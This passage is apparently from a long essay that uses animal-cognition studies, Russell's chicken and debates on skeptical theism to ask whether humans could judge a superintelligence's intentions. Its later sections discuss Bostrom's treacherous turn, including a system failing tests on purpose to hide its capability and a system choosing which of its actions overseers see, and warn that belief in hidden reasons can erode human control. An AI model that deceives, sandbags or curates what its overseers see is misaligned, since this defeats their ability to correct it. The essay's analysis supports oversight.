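Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) adapted the design for 51 pet dogs in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. The dogs could walk around the partition and take the food left on the experimenter's side. The researchers expected a dog to hesitate if the experimenter had kept the food on purpose, and to go straight to it if she had meant the dog to have it. On average, a dog spent 43 per cent of its total waiting time in the unwilling condition, 32 per cent in the clumsy condition and 25 per cent in the blocked one. Thirteen dogs sat or lay down, on 17 occasions in total, 11 of them in the unwilling condition. Dogs often do this to appease someone, or because people have rewarded them for it before.

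Völter and colleagues then tested 48 other dogs with a fence they could not get around, so a dog's willingness to stay at the panel indicated how much it still expected to be fed. The dogs spent more time away from the panel when the experimenter teased them than when she was clumsy, and they looked away from her more often. A second experiment with 48 new dogs found the same difference in time away. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. In the first experiment, a computer also tracked each dog through eight cameras, which reduced the risk that human scorers saw what they hoped to see.

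Several other species have also reacted differently to unwilling and unable people:

| Species | Number tested | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 12 | Begged more from a teasing person than an obstructed one, and left sooner than with a clumsy one |
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | Reacted differently to teasing and clumsy people |
| Tonkean macaques | 15 | Grabbed more at a teasing person's food, and begged less, than with an obstructed one |
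| Grey parrots | 3 | Reacted differently to teasing and obstructed people |
| Horses | 21 | Reacted differently to teasing and clumsy people |
| Dogs (Schünemann and colleagues) | 51 | Waited longer before fetching food that a person had withheld on purpose |
| Dogs (Völter and colleagues) | 96 | Spent more time away from a teasing person than a clumsy one |

Some of these samples are tiny, but it is hard to dismiss the general finding that many animals notice some difference between a person who will not feed them and one who cannot. It is less clear that they notice the intention. Chimpanzees begged more from the unwilling person and macaques begged less, and a researcher could explain either result afterwards as the natural response to being teased.

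### Intentions or surface cues?

Call and Tomasello (2008) describe a more sceptical view, which they once held, that chimpanzees and other primates can often use past experience to predict what others will do, but do not understand the goals and beliefs behind that behaviour. A pet dog usually gets a piece of sausage that somebody drops in the kitchen, and usually does not get food that somebody snatches away. A dog that had learned these two patterns from experience would wait for the clumsy person and give up on the teasing one without knowing that either intended anything.

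The dogs in the 2021 experiment could also have used the experimenter's voice as a clue, because she exclaimed "ha-ha!" when she withheld the food, "oops!" when she dropped it and "oh!" when the gap was closed. Völter and colleagues removed this clue by having their experimenter stay silent, keep a neutral expression and wear a face mask. But her hand still moved differently when she teased than when she dropped the food.

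The blocked condition can avoid this problem, since the hand can make much the same movement whether the hole is open or covered. Its weakness is that the animal can see or feel that the hole is covered. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, found that macaques spent 35 per cent of each trial trying to grab a raisin from an unwilling person, and only 14 per cent when she was unable to hand it over. But the hole was open when the person was unwilling and shut when she was unable, and a monkey has more reason to reach through an open hole whatever it thinks of the person. The dogs that could not get around the fence spent even more time away from the person with the blocked panel than from the one who teased them, although the person with the blocked panel was supposed to be willing to feed them. Their chances of getting the sausage explain this better than her intention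 does.

Other experiments suggest that animals see people as more than moving objects. Canteloup and Meunier mention that capuchin monkeys distinguished between unwilling and unable humans but not between inanimate rods that acted out the same events. In *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014) measured how long dogs looked at a scene. The dogs first saw a person repeatedly approach and touch one of two objects. After the objects had swapped places, the dogs looked longer when the person took the old path to the other object than when she took a new path to the same object, as if the change of goal surprised them more than the change of route. This pattern did not appear when a black box moved in the person's place. Dogs may attribute goals to people and not to boxes, but they also have far more practice at predicting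 people, which could explain the difference.

If a dog understood that one person was mean and another clumsy, we might expect it to remember. Völter and colleagues tested this by having a different woman play each role, then letting the dogs approach either one. Of the 47 dogs that approached anyone, 47 per cent went to the clumsy woman first, which is no better than chance. When the two women pointed at different bowls, the dogs followed the clumsy one 46 per cent of the time. Both women had also fed the dogs successfully between the failures, which may have cancelled out any grudge. *Do dogs form reputations of humans?* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs did come to prefer a generous person to a selfish one after repeated dealings with both. But generous people hand over more food, so the dogs could have learned this preference just from how much food each person gave them.

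Results for apes and monkeys are also mixed. In another test, an experimenter deliberately marks one box and accidentally drops the marker on a second, and the animal must choose the box with the food. Canteloup and Meunier report that chimpanzees and orangutans chose the deliberately marked box more often, but that a similar experiment with chimpanzees failed to show this. Tonkean macaques showed no sign of recognising the experimenter's goal in the marker test, although they behaved differently towards unwilling and unable people in the earlier one.

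The most recent result is also negative. In *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* (Bastos, Foster and colleagues, 2026), 20 dogs watched one person open two gates and another fail to open either. The two people then stood at different gates while the dog's owner called it from the far side. A dog that had worked out which person was competent should have gone to her gate, but the dogs did not reliably do so. Another 20 dogs saw both people open the same gate and fail to open the other, and did not reliably choose the gate that worked. These experiments tested whether dogs recognize skill and faulty gates, not intent, and each dog had only two trials. They are still relevant to intent because an observer who sees an action fail needs to know whether the person or the object was responsible before inferring what the person wanted.

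To separate the two readings, researchers would need actions that look identical but differ in intent, where the animal can tell them apart only by using something it has learned for itself. Suppose a dog pokes its nose at two frames and learns that the blue one is empty and the yellow one holds a sheet of glass too clean to see. Anna sits behind the blue frame and Ben behind the yellow one. Each moves a piece of sausage up to the frame, stops, and takes it back in the same way. Only Anna could have handed it over. Later the dog meets them both in a room without frames. If it responds only to gestures, it has no reason to prefer either person, but if it understood why the sausage never came, it should prefer Ben.

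Frustration could produce the same preference, because the dog expected food at the open frame and might associate its disappointment with Anna. Repeating the experiment with two mechanical arms in place of the people could test this. If the dogs avoided the arm that had been behind the open frame just as strongly, they would not need any idea of intention to avoid Anna.

Even a clear success in these experiments would be weak evidence that a lion could judge a surgeon's intentions, because dogs already understand what it means to be given a sausage, whereas a lion does not understand surgery. The experiments also test only whether dogs recognize what a person intends at that moment, which is a poor guide to whether the person has the animal's good at heart. An owner who teases her dog may be devoted to it, and a farmer who drops the feed while trying to give it to an animal may be fattening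 that animal for market.

### At the vet's

A pet's visit to the vet is the closest everyday match to the lion's situation, because the animal doesn't know what an infection is or why a stranger is holding it down. Many dogs tremble on the examination table or try to get away, and some owners have to drag or carry them inside. Cats often have a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure at the clinic than at home, which can lead a vet to diagnose high blood pressure in a healthy cat.

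Animals can fear a well-meaning vet without believing that the vet is hostile, just as many people fear a dentist they trust completely. Their fear therefore may not be the same mistake as the false alarm in the story, although it looks similar. A dog on a steel table may be reacting to the slippery surface, the smell of other frightened animals or the memory of an injection, without having formed any view of the vet's motives. A dog that has had only painless visits may walk in happily without understanding any more medicine than a frightened dog does.

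### Training a lion to offer its tail

Zookeepers can go further and teach a dangerous animal to take part in its own medical care. Many zoos train lions to lie against the mesh of their enclosure and let a vet take blood from a vein in the tail, or to press a flank against the mesh for an injection. The lion is awake and free to walk away. A typical programme goes like this:

1. The keeper blows a whistle and gives the lion a piece of meat, over and over, until the lion expects meat after the whistle. The keeper can then use the whistle to mark the exact moment at which the lion does something right.
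2. The lion learns to touch a ball on the end of a stick with its nose. By moving the ball, the keeper can guide it into position along the mesh.
3. A second keeper draws the tail through a gap at the bottom of the mesh. The first keeper rewards the lion for leaving it there, initially for a second or two and later for several minutes.
4. The second keeper introduces the parts of the procedure one at a time, such as a firm grip, a wet swab and the pressure of a blunt object. If the lion pulls away, they go back to a step it was comfortable with.
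5. The vet uses a real needle. Afterwards the keepers continue to hold sessions without one, so that most sessions remain painless.

The lion does not know what a blood test is, and it could not follow an explanation of why anyone wants its blood. But it has learned that when these people ask for its tail in this place, nothing very bad happens and it gets meat. That is enough for it to tolerate a needle that it would otherwise treat as an attack. A weaker mind can therefore accept an action without understanding it, so the false alarm in the story is not inevitable. It happens partly because the wild lion has never met the surgeon.

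The lion's learning is also narrow. A new vet or an unfamiliar instrument may make it refuse, and a single painful session can undo weeks of training. When the lion refuses, keepers go back to an earlier step. The lion has some control because it can end a session by standing up, and a keeper who wants it to cooperate next month has a reason to let it leave.

However, the lion's trust doesn't depend on the keepers' motives. The same whistle, meat and patience would work for a trafficker who wanted to sedate it easily. Even at a good zoo, a lion will offer its flank for a vaccination, for the anaesthetic before an operation and, when it is old and in pain, for the sedative before the vet puts it down. It can't tell these injections apart because the keepers deliberately make them feel the same.

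The keepers also control what evidence the lion gets. They choose which procedures it experiences and in what order, and they make each step small enough not to alarm it. An overseer of a superintelligence would be in a position similar to the lion's if the system could choose which of its actions people saw. If people then saw a long series of actions that turned out well, they would learn mainly that the system was good at choosing what to show them.

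### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell made a related point in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He noted that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, and that such expectations can mislead. The man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck, and Russell concluded that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken. He was writing about induction, or reasoning from past cases to future ones, and his main concern was what justifies expecting the sun to rise tomorrow.

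Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for this kind of prediction, can put numbers on the chicken's mistake. After *n* successes in *n* trials, it gives the probability of another success as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A chicken that applied it after its first feeding would estimate a 67 per cent chance of being fed the next day. The estimate would rise with each daily feeding and be highest on the day the chicken was killed. Commercial farms usually kill meat chickens at about six weeks, and after 42 days of regular meals the estimate would be 43 in 44, or almost 98 per cent.

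The chicken's arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that the chance of being fed is the same every day. The farmer will feed the chicken only until it is heavy enough to sell, so every meal brings its slaughter closer, even though the chicken counts each one as evidence of safety.

Cattle make the same mistake in a setting even more like a clinic. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, who has designed handling equipment for much of the meat industry, has described watching cattle behave the same way walking up a narrow chute to slaughter as others did walking up a similar chute to be vaccinated. Cattle that balk in these chutes typically do so at things such as a dangling chain or a reflection on wet metal, which have nothing to do with what the people intend. An animal may therefore be frightened on its way to a vaccination or calm on its way to slaughter, so its feelings are no guide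 to which is happening.

Humans have treated both the chicken and the zoo lion very well, and both animals are right to expect that tomorrow will probably resemble today. But neither can learn from its own treatment what will happen when the person's interests change. More days of the same treatment add very little evidence about this, as the earlier calculations about pretence showed. The chicken would learn more from what happened to one older chicken than from another month of meals.

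A human visitor could easily find out whether the chickens or the lions are in more danger. She could ask what happened to last year's animals, or look at how the farm and the zoo make their money. She would need information from outside the feeding record, but no special insight into the farmer's character. Some of that information concerns the stronger party's incentives, which may be easier to check than its feelings. The most useful information is what eventually happened to earlier animals kept by the same people, and no comparable record will exist for the first superintelligence.

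## What have philosophers of religion said about judging a being whose reasons are hidden?

Believers in God also have to judge a being with no predecessors whose record they could check. They believe that God governs the world, yet some of what God allows looks cruel or senseless. If God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, it is hard to explain why people and animals suffer so much. Philosophers call this the *problem of evil*, where "evil" includes pain and disease as well as wickedness. One answer is that God has good reasons that humans cannot see, and its defenders have told stories much like that of the lion and the surgeon.

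### The bear and the surgeon

The philosopher Peter Kreeft told the journalist Lee Strobel a story about a bear in a trap, which Strobel printed in *The Case for Faith* (2000). As Preaching Today's *Purpose of Pain* retells it, a hunter finds the trapped bear, feels sorry for it and wants to free it. He can't win its confidence, so he shoots it full of drugs, which the bear takes for an attack. He then has to push the bear further into the trap to release the tension on the spring. If the bear were half awake at that point, it would be even more certain that the hunter was its enemy.

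In *A Grief Observed* (1961), his notes on mourning his wife, C. S. Lewis imagines a surgeon "whose intentions are wholly good" and argues that the kinder the surgeon is, the more relentlessly he will go on cutting. If he stopped halfway because the patient begged him to, all the pain so far would have been for nothing. Christianity Today's *An Angry Mountain Lion Resists His Rescuers* quotes Lewis beside the true story of a mountain lion that growled at the officials freeing it from a bobcat trap in Utah. A torturer would also ignore begging, so a patient can't use the surgeon's response to it as a test of goodwill. Lewis knew this, and elsewhere in the book he considers whether God might be a "Cosmic Sadist".

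Kreeft reasonably asks how a finite human could be sure that God has no good reason for allowing suffering. But he concludes that people can trust God as the bear could have trusted the hunter, and this does not follow. The bear would have been right to trust this particular hunter, but it had no way of knowing that, and most hunters who approach a trapped bear intend to kill it. Gerkin (2001) raises this problem in *Objection #1*, an atheist's reply to the interview, by asking how humans can know that God is good if they can't judge him by the suffering he causes or allows.

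Gerkin also objects that an omnipotent rescuer would not need the dart. The hunter hurts the bear because he has no painless way to free it, whereas God could simply open the trap. Howard-Snyder (1999), in *God, Evil, and Suffering*, answers such objections by distinguishing limits of power from limits of logic. A lifeguard might let one swimmer drown to save three others because he can't reach them all, an excuse God doesn't have. But even an omnipotent being can't do what is logically impossible, such as make a married bachelor. If some great good could not exist without suffering, which Howard-Snyder admits is "a big if", God might have to allow the suffering.

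A superintelligence would be more like the lifeguard than like God. It would still be constrained by the laws of physics, limited time and people who might not cooperate, so it might have to hurt someone to help them. Gerkin's objection does not rule this out, but it becomes stronger as the rescuer becomes more capable. The vet needs the dart partly because she can't explain the operation to the lion. A system that could talk to its patients and invent gentler treatments should need to hurt them much less often, so overseers should be slower to believe that a more capable system had no alternative.

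### From "I see no reason" to "there is no reason"

Much of the modern academic debate started with a 1979 paper by the philosopher William Rowe. His main example, which he revisits in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (Rowe, 2006), is a fawn that suffers terrible burns in a forest fire and lies in agony for five days before it dies. Lightning started the fire, so nobody can blame the misuse of human free will. Rowe calls an evil *pointless* if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse. He then argues:

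1. Some suffering, such as the fawn's, is probably pointless.
2. If God exists, no suffering is pointless.
3. Therefore God probably does not exist.

Rowe defends the first premise by arguing that nobody can think of a good that would require the fawn to suffer for five days rather than four or none.

Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (Wykstra, 1984). He argued that failing to see a reason for suffering is evidence that there is none only if we would expect to see the reason. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no dog can conclude that there is no dog, but can't conclude the same about fleas, which they wouldn't expect to see anyway. Wykstra thought that God's reasons were more like the fleas. He compared humans to a month-old baby, which can't work out why its parents let it undergo something painful.

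This reply became the basis of *skeptical theism*, the view that failing to see a good reason for an evil is weak evidence that God has none. Atheists can accept this view because it concerns the limits of human knowledge and doesn't assert that God exists. It explains the lion's mistake about the surgeon. The lion sees no good reason for the cut in its neck, but it wouldn't see one even if one existed.

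Wykstra's rule is hard to dispute in the garage example, but philosophers have had trouble stating it precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Skeptical Theism* describes a version under which a belief is reasonable only if the evidence would probably have been different had the belief been false. That version would rule out much ordinary reasoning. Suppose a day-care centre tells a mother that her child has slept at nap time every day for three months, and she concludes that he is asleep today. Her evidence would be the same if he were awake today. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated the rule in terms of probability. Roughly, evidence can move someone from doubt to belief only if it would be less than 50 per cent likely if the belief were false.

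Rowe could also argue by induction that no good known to humans would justify the fawn's suffering, so probably no good at all would. Michael Bergmann (2001) objected that this treats the goods people know about as a fair sample. A gardener who has grown only habaneros should not draw conclusions about all hot peppers. Bergmann proposed three skeptical theses, that people have no good reason to think that:

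- the possible goods they know of are representative of all possible goods
- the possible evils they know of are representative of all possible evils
- the connections they know of between goods and the permission of evils are representative of all such connections.

A lion could be ignorant in only the last of these ways. It values being able to breathe but doesn't know that its breathing depends on somebody cutting its neck. Bergmann claims only that people can't tell whether their knowledge of good and evil is a biased sample. Rowe conceded that this objection had somewhat reduced his confidence.

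However, he denied that God's greater knowledge makes the reasons for suffering likely to be hidden. God may know of goods that humans can't imagine, but it doesn't follow that he allows suffering for their sake. If the good is for the sufferer, the sufferer should usually be able to recognise it when it arrives, as the lion does when it wakes without the snare. This argument applies well to any benevolent agent, which should eventually do people some good that they can notice. Skeptical theists reply that wiser parents plan further ahead, so God's purposes may lie in a very distant future. A superintelligence might plan far ahead too, but if it always placed the benefits beyond its overseers' lifetimes, they could never discover whether it was lying.

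Perrine and Wykstra argue that thousands of unexplained evils don't necessarily add up to strong evidence against God, even if each is weak evidence. Unexplained suffering counts against a God who always explains himself, but once that kind of God has been ruled out, more suffering of the same kind does nothing to rule out a God who rarely explains. Similarly, the lion's repeated recoveries don't necessarily add up to strong evidence that the surgeon is benevolent.

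But the defender of a silent God must also show that such a God was plausible to begin with, since one can protect almost any belief by adding assumptions. Astronomers once kept the earth at the centre of the universe by adding extra loops to the planets' orbits. An overseer who has to assume a new hidden purpose every time a system does something alarming is similarly protecting the belief that the system is benevolent.

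### Parents at the bedside

Rowe thinks the comparison with parents counts against God. Good parents may have to leave a sick child in hospital with strangers and nasty medicine, and the child may be too young to understand why. But they visit as often as they can, comfort the child and assure it of their love. They don't use the nurses' care as a reason to go on holiday. Rowe says many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered horribly without any sense that God was with them. In a 2012 paper, Trent Dougherty took up the same weakness and called the parent analogy "unfinished business" for skeptical theists.

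Skeptical theists can answer that God may have a hidden reason for staying silent too. Rowe admits he can't refute this, but the answer makes it harder to say what a good God would do. In 1989 Paul Draper compared belief in God with the hypothesis that whatever produced life is indifferent to it. Pain and pleasure mostly serve biological functions, such as keeping an animal away from fire, and they come to good and bad people alike. Draper argued that indifference predicts this pattern better than a loving God does. Some skeptical theists reply that humans don't know enough about God's purposes to say what pattern he would produce. If so, happy events aren't evidence of his love either, because nobody can say a loving God would make them more likely.

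The bedside test would be fairer to a superintelligence than to a vet. A vet can't comfort a wild lion, since the sound of her voice would frighten it more. A system that understood people well could presumably tell them something about why it was hurting them and how long the pain would last. If it didn't, that would be some evidence of indifference. But comforting words wouldn't be much evidence of love, because an indifferent system could say them just as easily.

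The parent analogy also depends on the assumption that the parents love the child. A baby's trust is usually safe because evolution has given most human parents a strong attachment to their children, regardless of what the baby understands about them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested building something like maternal care into AI, but we can't assume that a system has it just because it is much cleverer than the people it looks after.

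### Hidden reasons to stand aside, and to lie

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy (2003) argued that skeptical theism threatens everyday moral judgement. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) illustrates the objection with a walker who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. Most people would say that the walker must help. But a skeptical theist believes that God would allow the child's suffering only for a good reason, and that humans should not expect to see that reason. On this view, for all the walker knows, untying the child would prevent some greater good.

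Defenders have several replies:

- God has commanded people to help one another, so the walker can follow the command without knowing God's plans.
- The good may depend on God's not interfering, and not on the harm itself. A father who lets his daughter decide whether to do her homework wants her to learn responsibility, and he doesn't need her to fail the test.
- People may understand the considerations that determine what humans ought to do, even if they don't understand those that apply to God.
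- Nobody knows all the consequences of an action anyway. If duties depend on all of them, everyone is in doubt about their duties, whether or not they accept skeptical theism.

The homework reply seems the most useful of these because it lets the walker help without spoiling anything. But it works only if God's purpose is to leave the choice to people, and a skeptical theist can't be sure of that.

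The objection is most serious for someone already convinced that a good being is in charge, and this applies equally to someone overseeing an intelligent system. Suppose a system that runs a city's electricity grid cuts off a hospital for no reason its engineers can see. Engineers who are unsure whether the system is benevolent will restore the power and investigate, but engineers who are certain that it is benevolent and understands far more than they do may leave the hospital dark. Believing in hidden reasons can therefore lead people to give up the control they would need to correct a mistake.

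Erik Wielenberg (2010) added that a God with hidden reasons to allow suffering might also have hidden reasons to lie. This matters because believers rely on God's word for some of their most important beliefs, such as the belief in life after death. Rowe similarly argued that, for all a skeptical theist knows, saving Satan and the other fallen angels would be a greater good than giving humans eternal life, and God might be unable to do both.

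Bergmann and others reply that people can know many things without first ruling out that God is deceiving them. For example, they can know there is a tree in the garden by looking at it. This reply is less helpful for claims about the afterlife, which nobody can observe.

An overseer has a similar problem with what a superintelligence tells people. Doctors can test its claim that a new drug cures malaria, but people have no way to test its claim that it will still care about humans once it no longer needs them. Even proof that it means well would not show that it is honest, because it might lie for benevolent reasons, as a doctor may hide bad news from a frightened patient.

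### An evil god has hidden reasons too

In *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Law asks why anyone should find a good god much more believable than an evil one. He imagines a creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and as wicked as possible. Most people reject this idea at once because the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty, but a believer in the evil god can answer them by reversing the usual defences of a good God. On this account, the evil god gave people free will so that they could choose to be cruel, even though some choose to be kind. He gives parents children to love so that they will suffer more if the children die.

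If these explanations seem too contrived, the believer can say that the evil god has reasons for allowing happiness that humans are too limited to understand. This defence is exactly as good as the corresponding defence of a good God. Wykstra's rule applies in the same way. If people would not expect to see an evil god's reasons for allowing a happy childhood, their failure to see any is only weak evidence that he has none.

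One reply is that the two gods are not equally likely to begin with. Danaher notes the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that a being who knew everything might have to be good, since it would know every moral truth. The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence, which would not know everything and might understand what is right without wanting to do it. Other believers rely on religious experience or on separate arguments that God exists and is good, but none of these replies uses hidden reasons as evidence of goodness.

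So hidden reasons can weaken the evidence against benevolence without providing evidence for it. At most they bring the likelihood ratio for an alarming act back to 1, which leaves the odds of benevolence unchanged. A lion that understood this would stop treating the dart as proof that the person with the rifle was an enemy, but it would still need some other reason to think the person was a friend.

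### The same argument about AI

Danaher's paper compares skeptical theism with Bostrom's treacherous turn, which Bostrom uses against critics who would test an AI system in a sealed environment and release it once it had behaved well for long enough. Danaher points out that skeptical theists and Bostrom both argue from the limits of human understanding that we can't infer what a being is like from how it seems. Skeptical theists make this argument about a God who seems to permit pointless evil, while Bostrom makes it about a machine that seems kind. Bostrom's argument is therefore closer to the defence of an evil god.

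The pretence could also be much harder to recognise than simple good behaviour. Bostrom suggests that a system might fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become. It might even behave badly and let its operators destroy it, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

Danaher offers two opposite conclusions from this and does not choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn leads to absurdity. If good behaviour can never reassure anybody, he writes, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a program that won a television quiz, might already be plotting against humanity. The other is that Bostrom is right and people should be even more worried than he is, perhaps enough to stop AI research. He adds that the case for worry may be stronger with AI than with God. Believers think that God made everything, so the whole world is evidence about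 him, while testers see only what a system does in an artificial setting.

The treacherous turn does not require people to suspect every machine, though the charge of absurdity is fair against anyone who does. There was no sign that Watson met the conditions for pretence, such as having long-term goals. For a system that did meet them, Danaher's more worrying conclusion is the better one about evidence from behaviour. People might still have other kinds of evidence for trusting such a system.

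*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that if an advanced AI could find out whether God has good reasons for the evils in the world, its workings would probably be as opaque to humans as the world God created. People would then have to decide whether to believe the AI, and they would have the same problem if they asked one superintelligence to vouch for another. The paper also argues that a correct explanation would not be enough, because people would need to understand God's reasons as part of their relationship with him.

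Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023) concludes that making AI share human interests is a problem with no solution, since people have argued about God for centuries with little satisfaction. But the comparison is incomplete, because people can take an AI system apart or build it differently, which theologians have never been able to do with God.

### The partisan and the stranger

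Basil Mitchell's parable, published in 1955, describes how someone might reasonably trust a person who later does alarming things. In an occupied country in wartime, a partisan meets a stranger and talks with him all night. The stranger says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and agrees. They never talk privately again. Sometimes the partisan sees the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes he sees him in police uniform, handing its members over to the enemy. He still tells his friends that the stranger is on their side.

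Mitchell says that the partisan treats the arrests as evidence against the stranger, but not as decisive evidence, because he also remembers that night. Suppose the conversation rightly made him think the odds were 99:1 that the stranger was loyal. A loyal commander working undercover might have to hand over a few of his own people to keep his disguise, so suppose each arrest is only three times as likely if the stranger is a traitor as if he is loyal. After one arrest the odds fall to 33:1, and after four they are still slightly in the stranger's favour. After a fifth they are about 5:2 against him. If the partisan had never met the stranger and had started at 1:1, a single arrest would have turned the odds against the stranger.

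The partisan's friends ask what the stranger would have to do to make the partisan admit he was wrong, and the partisan refuses to answer. Mitchell thinks nobody can say in advance when trust should end, since that depends partly on how strong the first impression was. This may suit religious faith, but an overseer would do better to set the limit early, before the system can explain away each new incident.

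Antony Flew replied to Mitchell that the stranger has excuses that God lacks. The stranger is only a man, so he may want to save the prisoners and be unable to, while an omnipotent God could always save them. A superintelligence would have some of the stranger's excuses, but fewer as its power grew.

The partisan's trust can be no better than the evidence he got that night. An enemy agent trying to infiltrate the resistance would also have stayed up until morning, seemed brave and sincere, and asked for the same promise. The figure of 99:1 is therefore justified only if few traitors could have been so convincing. The partisan could have sought other evidence by asking members of the resistance who their commander was. A superintelligence could probably impress almost anyone in conversation, so its overseers would need to base their initial trust on evidence it could not fake so easily, such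 as knowledge of how people built it.

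## Is a superintelligence to humans what a surgeon is to a lion?

Mitchell's partisan knew what a traitor was, could question the stranger, and could have asked other people about him. A wild lion can't do any of this with a surgeon. The lion-and-surgeon argument works only if a superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that they would be equally helpless, despite starting with several advantages the lion lacks.

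### What people have and lions lack

People's most obvious advantage over the lion is language, which would let them question a superintelligence. It might lie, but under extensive questioning it would have to keep its answers consistent with each other and with facts that people can look up.

People also understand that an action can have a hidden purpose. They know that surgeons cut patients to heal them and that farmers feed animals they plan to slaughter, so they can consider explanations that would never occur to the lion. They can also allow for purposes that nobody has imagined. But "some purpose beyond human imagination" fits every action equally well, so no observation counts for or against it.

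A lion knows little beyond what has happened to it, but people can pool what they learn through writing and institutions. A hospital can compare thousands of operations over decades and divide a hard problem among specialists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether people could ever properly evaluate an AI that governed them, notes that people already evaluate central banks and public health authorities, and argues that such evaluation may still work when the capability gap is moderate. The paper calls a system's reasoning structurally inaccessible if its decisions depend on mental operations that no human can perform, meaning that no technical improvement would make the reasoning accessible to people.

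Unlike the lion, people can ask a system to explain its decisions. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says that when a system makes a recommendation with serious consequences, somebody must be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out, how it might still fail, and whether it answered the right question. Judging the answers takes expertise, and the paper warns that a society can lose the people who have it. If a country stopped training mathematicians because machines proved theorems better, fewer people could notice when a machine had proved the wrong theorem.

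Finally, people will help make the agent they judge, whereas the lion had no part in training the surgeon. But AI developers have less control over what they make than engineers have over a bridge. Engineers design a bridge part by part from physical principles, so they can predict how it will behave in a storm. The developers of a modern AI system choose its size, its training data and a measure of success, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well. Nobody chooses those numbers individually or knows what most of them do. Even if people fully understood how the system worked, they might not be able to predict what a much more capable agent would do, since it could consider options they had never thought of.

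Breeders produced gentle dogs long before anyone knew what a gene was, so people can shape a character without understanding how it works. But breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and no single bad dog could have ended dog breeding.

### Is any idea closed to the human mind?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a superintelligence could have thoughts that humans are unable to follow. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if human brains merely lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He also argues that brains cannot lack some special kind of computation, because any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.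 The only possibility left is that humans could not explain some things whatever help they had, and Deutsch considers this no better than believing in the supernatural.

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes Deutsch's conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". A universal explainer can in principle understand anything that can be understood. According to the podcast notes to Christian Transhumanism's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, this means there is no categorical difference between humans and a superintelligent AI. The lion would then be a poor model for humanity, because lions can't explain anything, while people could explain everything a superintelligence could, but much more slowly.

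The weak point is the step from computing to explaining. A bright five-year-old could learn a handful of rules for manipulating symbols and, with unlimited time and paper, use them to run any program, including one that designs jet engines, while understanding nothing about engines. Deutsch accepts that explaining takes more than computing. He thinks it also takes a kind of creativity that people have and chimpanzees lack. But nobody knows how that creativity works, so the proof that computers are universal doesn't show that human creativity is universal too. The successes of science don't settle the question either, because they include only ideas that people were able to have.

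The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his colleagues defend a more modest optimism. They distinguish having a correct theory from having an intuitive feel for what it describes. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but physicists can write down the equations, test their predictions and teach beginners with the metaphor of a ball on a rubber sheet. Human brains have barely changed since the Stone Age, but such tools and metaphors let people study things evolution never prepared them for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar optimism to AI. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans could understand AI systems given enough time and the right cognitive tools.

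The opposing view comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who introduced the term *cognitive closure* in 1989. A mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing, as a monkey's mind is closed to electrons. McGinn argues that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection and the brain by observation, but neither reveals the link, and he sees no way to reason from one to the other. He thinks that the link itself is not magical and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

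Boudry and his colleagues object that McGinn shows only that people would struggle to find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, not that nobody could state it. The problem may also just be unsolved, as many problems were before someone solved them. Still, every other species seems unable to understand a great deal, and it would be remarkable if humans were the first with no such limits. Deutsch answers that a small change can remove every limit at once. For example, Roman numerals need new letters for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number. His argument explains how people could have become able to understand anything, but it doesn't show that they did.

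Even if McGinn is right, the lion-and-surgeon argument works only if humans are unable to understand whatever would reveal a superintelligence's goals. That is a much stronger claim than saying its physics would baffle them. The stronger claim might be true of some goals, since people can recognise a plan to harm them only if they can form some idea of the harm.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether something like closure already applies to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They call a distinction that a model makes and uses a *xeno-representation* if no human concept matches it. One mathematical argument they give starts from the fact that any description in words, equations or code is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a numbered list. If a model's internal state can vary continuously,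 there are infinitely many states, and there are too many ways of dividing them into two groups to fit in even an infinite list, so some of these distinctions must have no finite description.

Real networks, however, store numbers with limited precision, so they have only a finite number of states. There are 2 to the power of *N* ways to divide *N* states into two groups. Each division can be described, if only by listing all the states in one group. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the problem for real networks is the length of these descriptions, which can still be unmanageable. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states, and the number of ways to divide those states into two groups has 309 digits.

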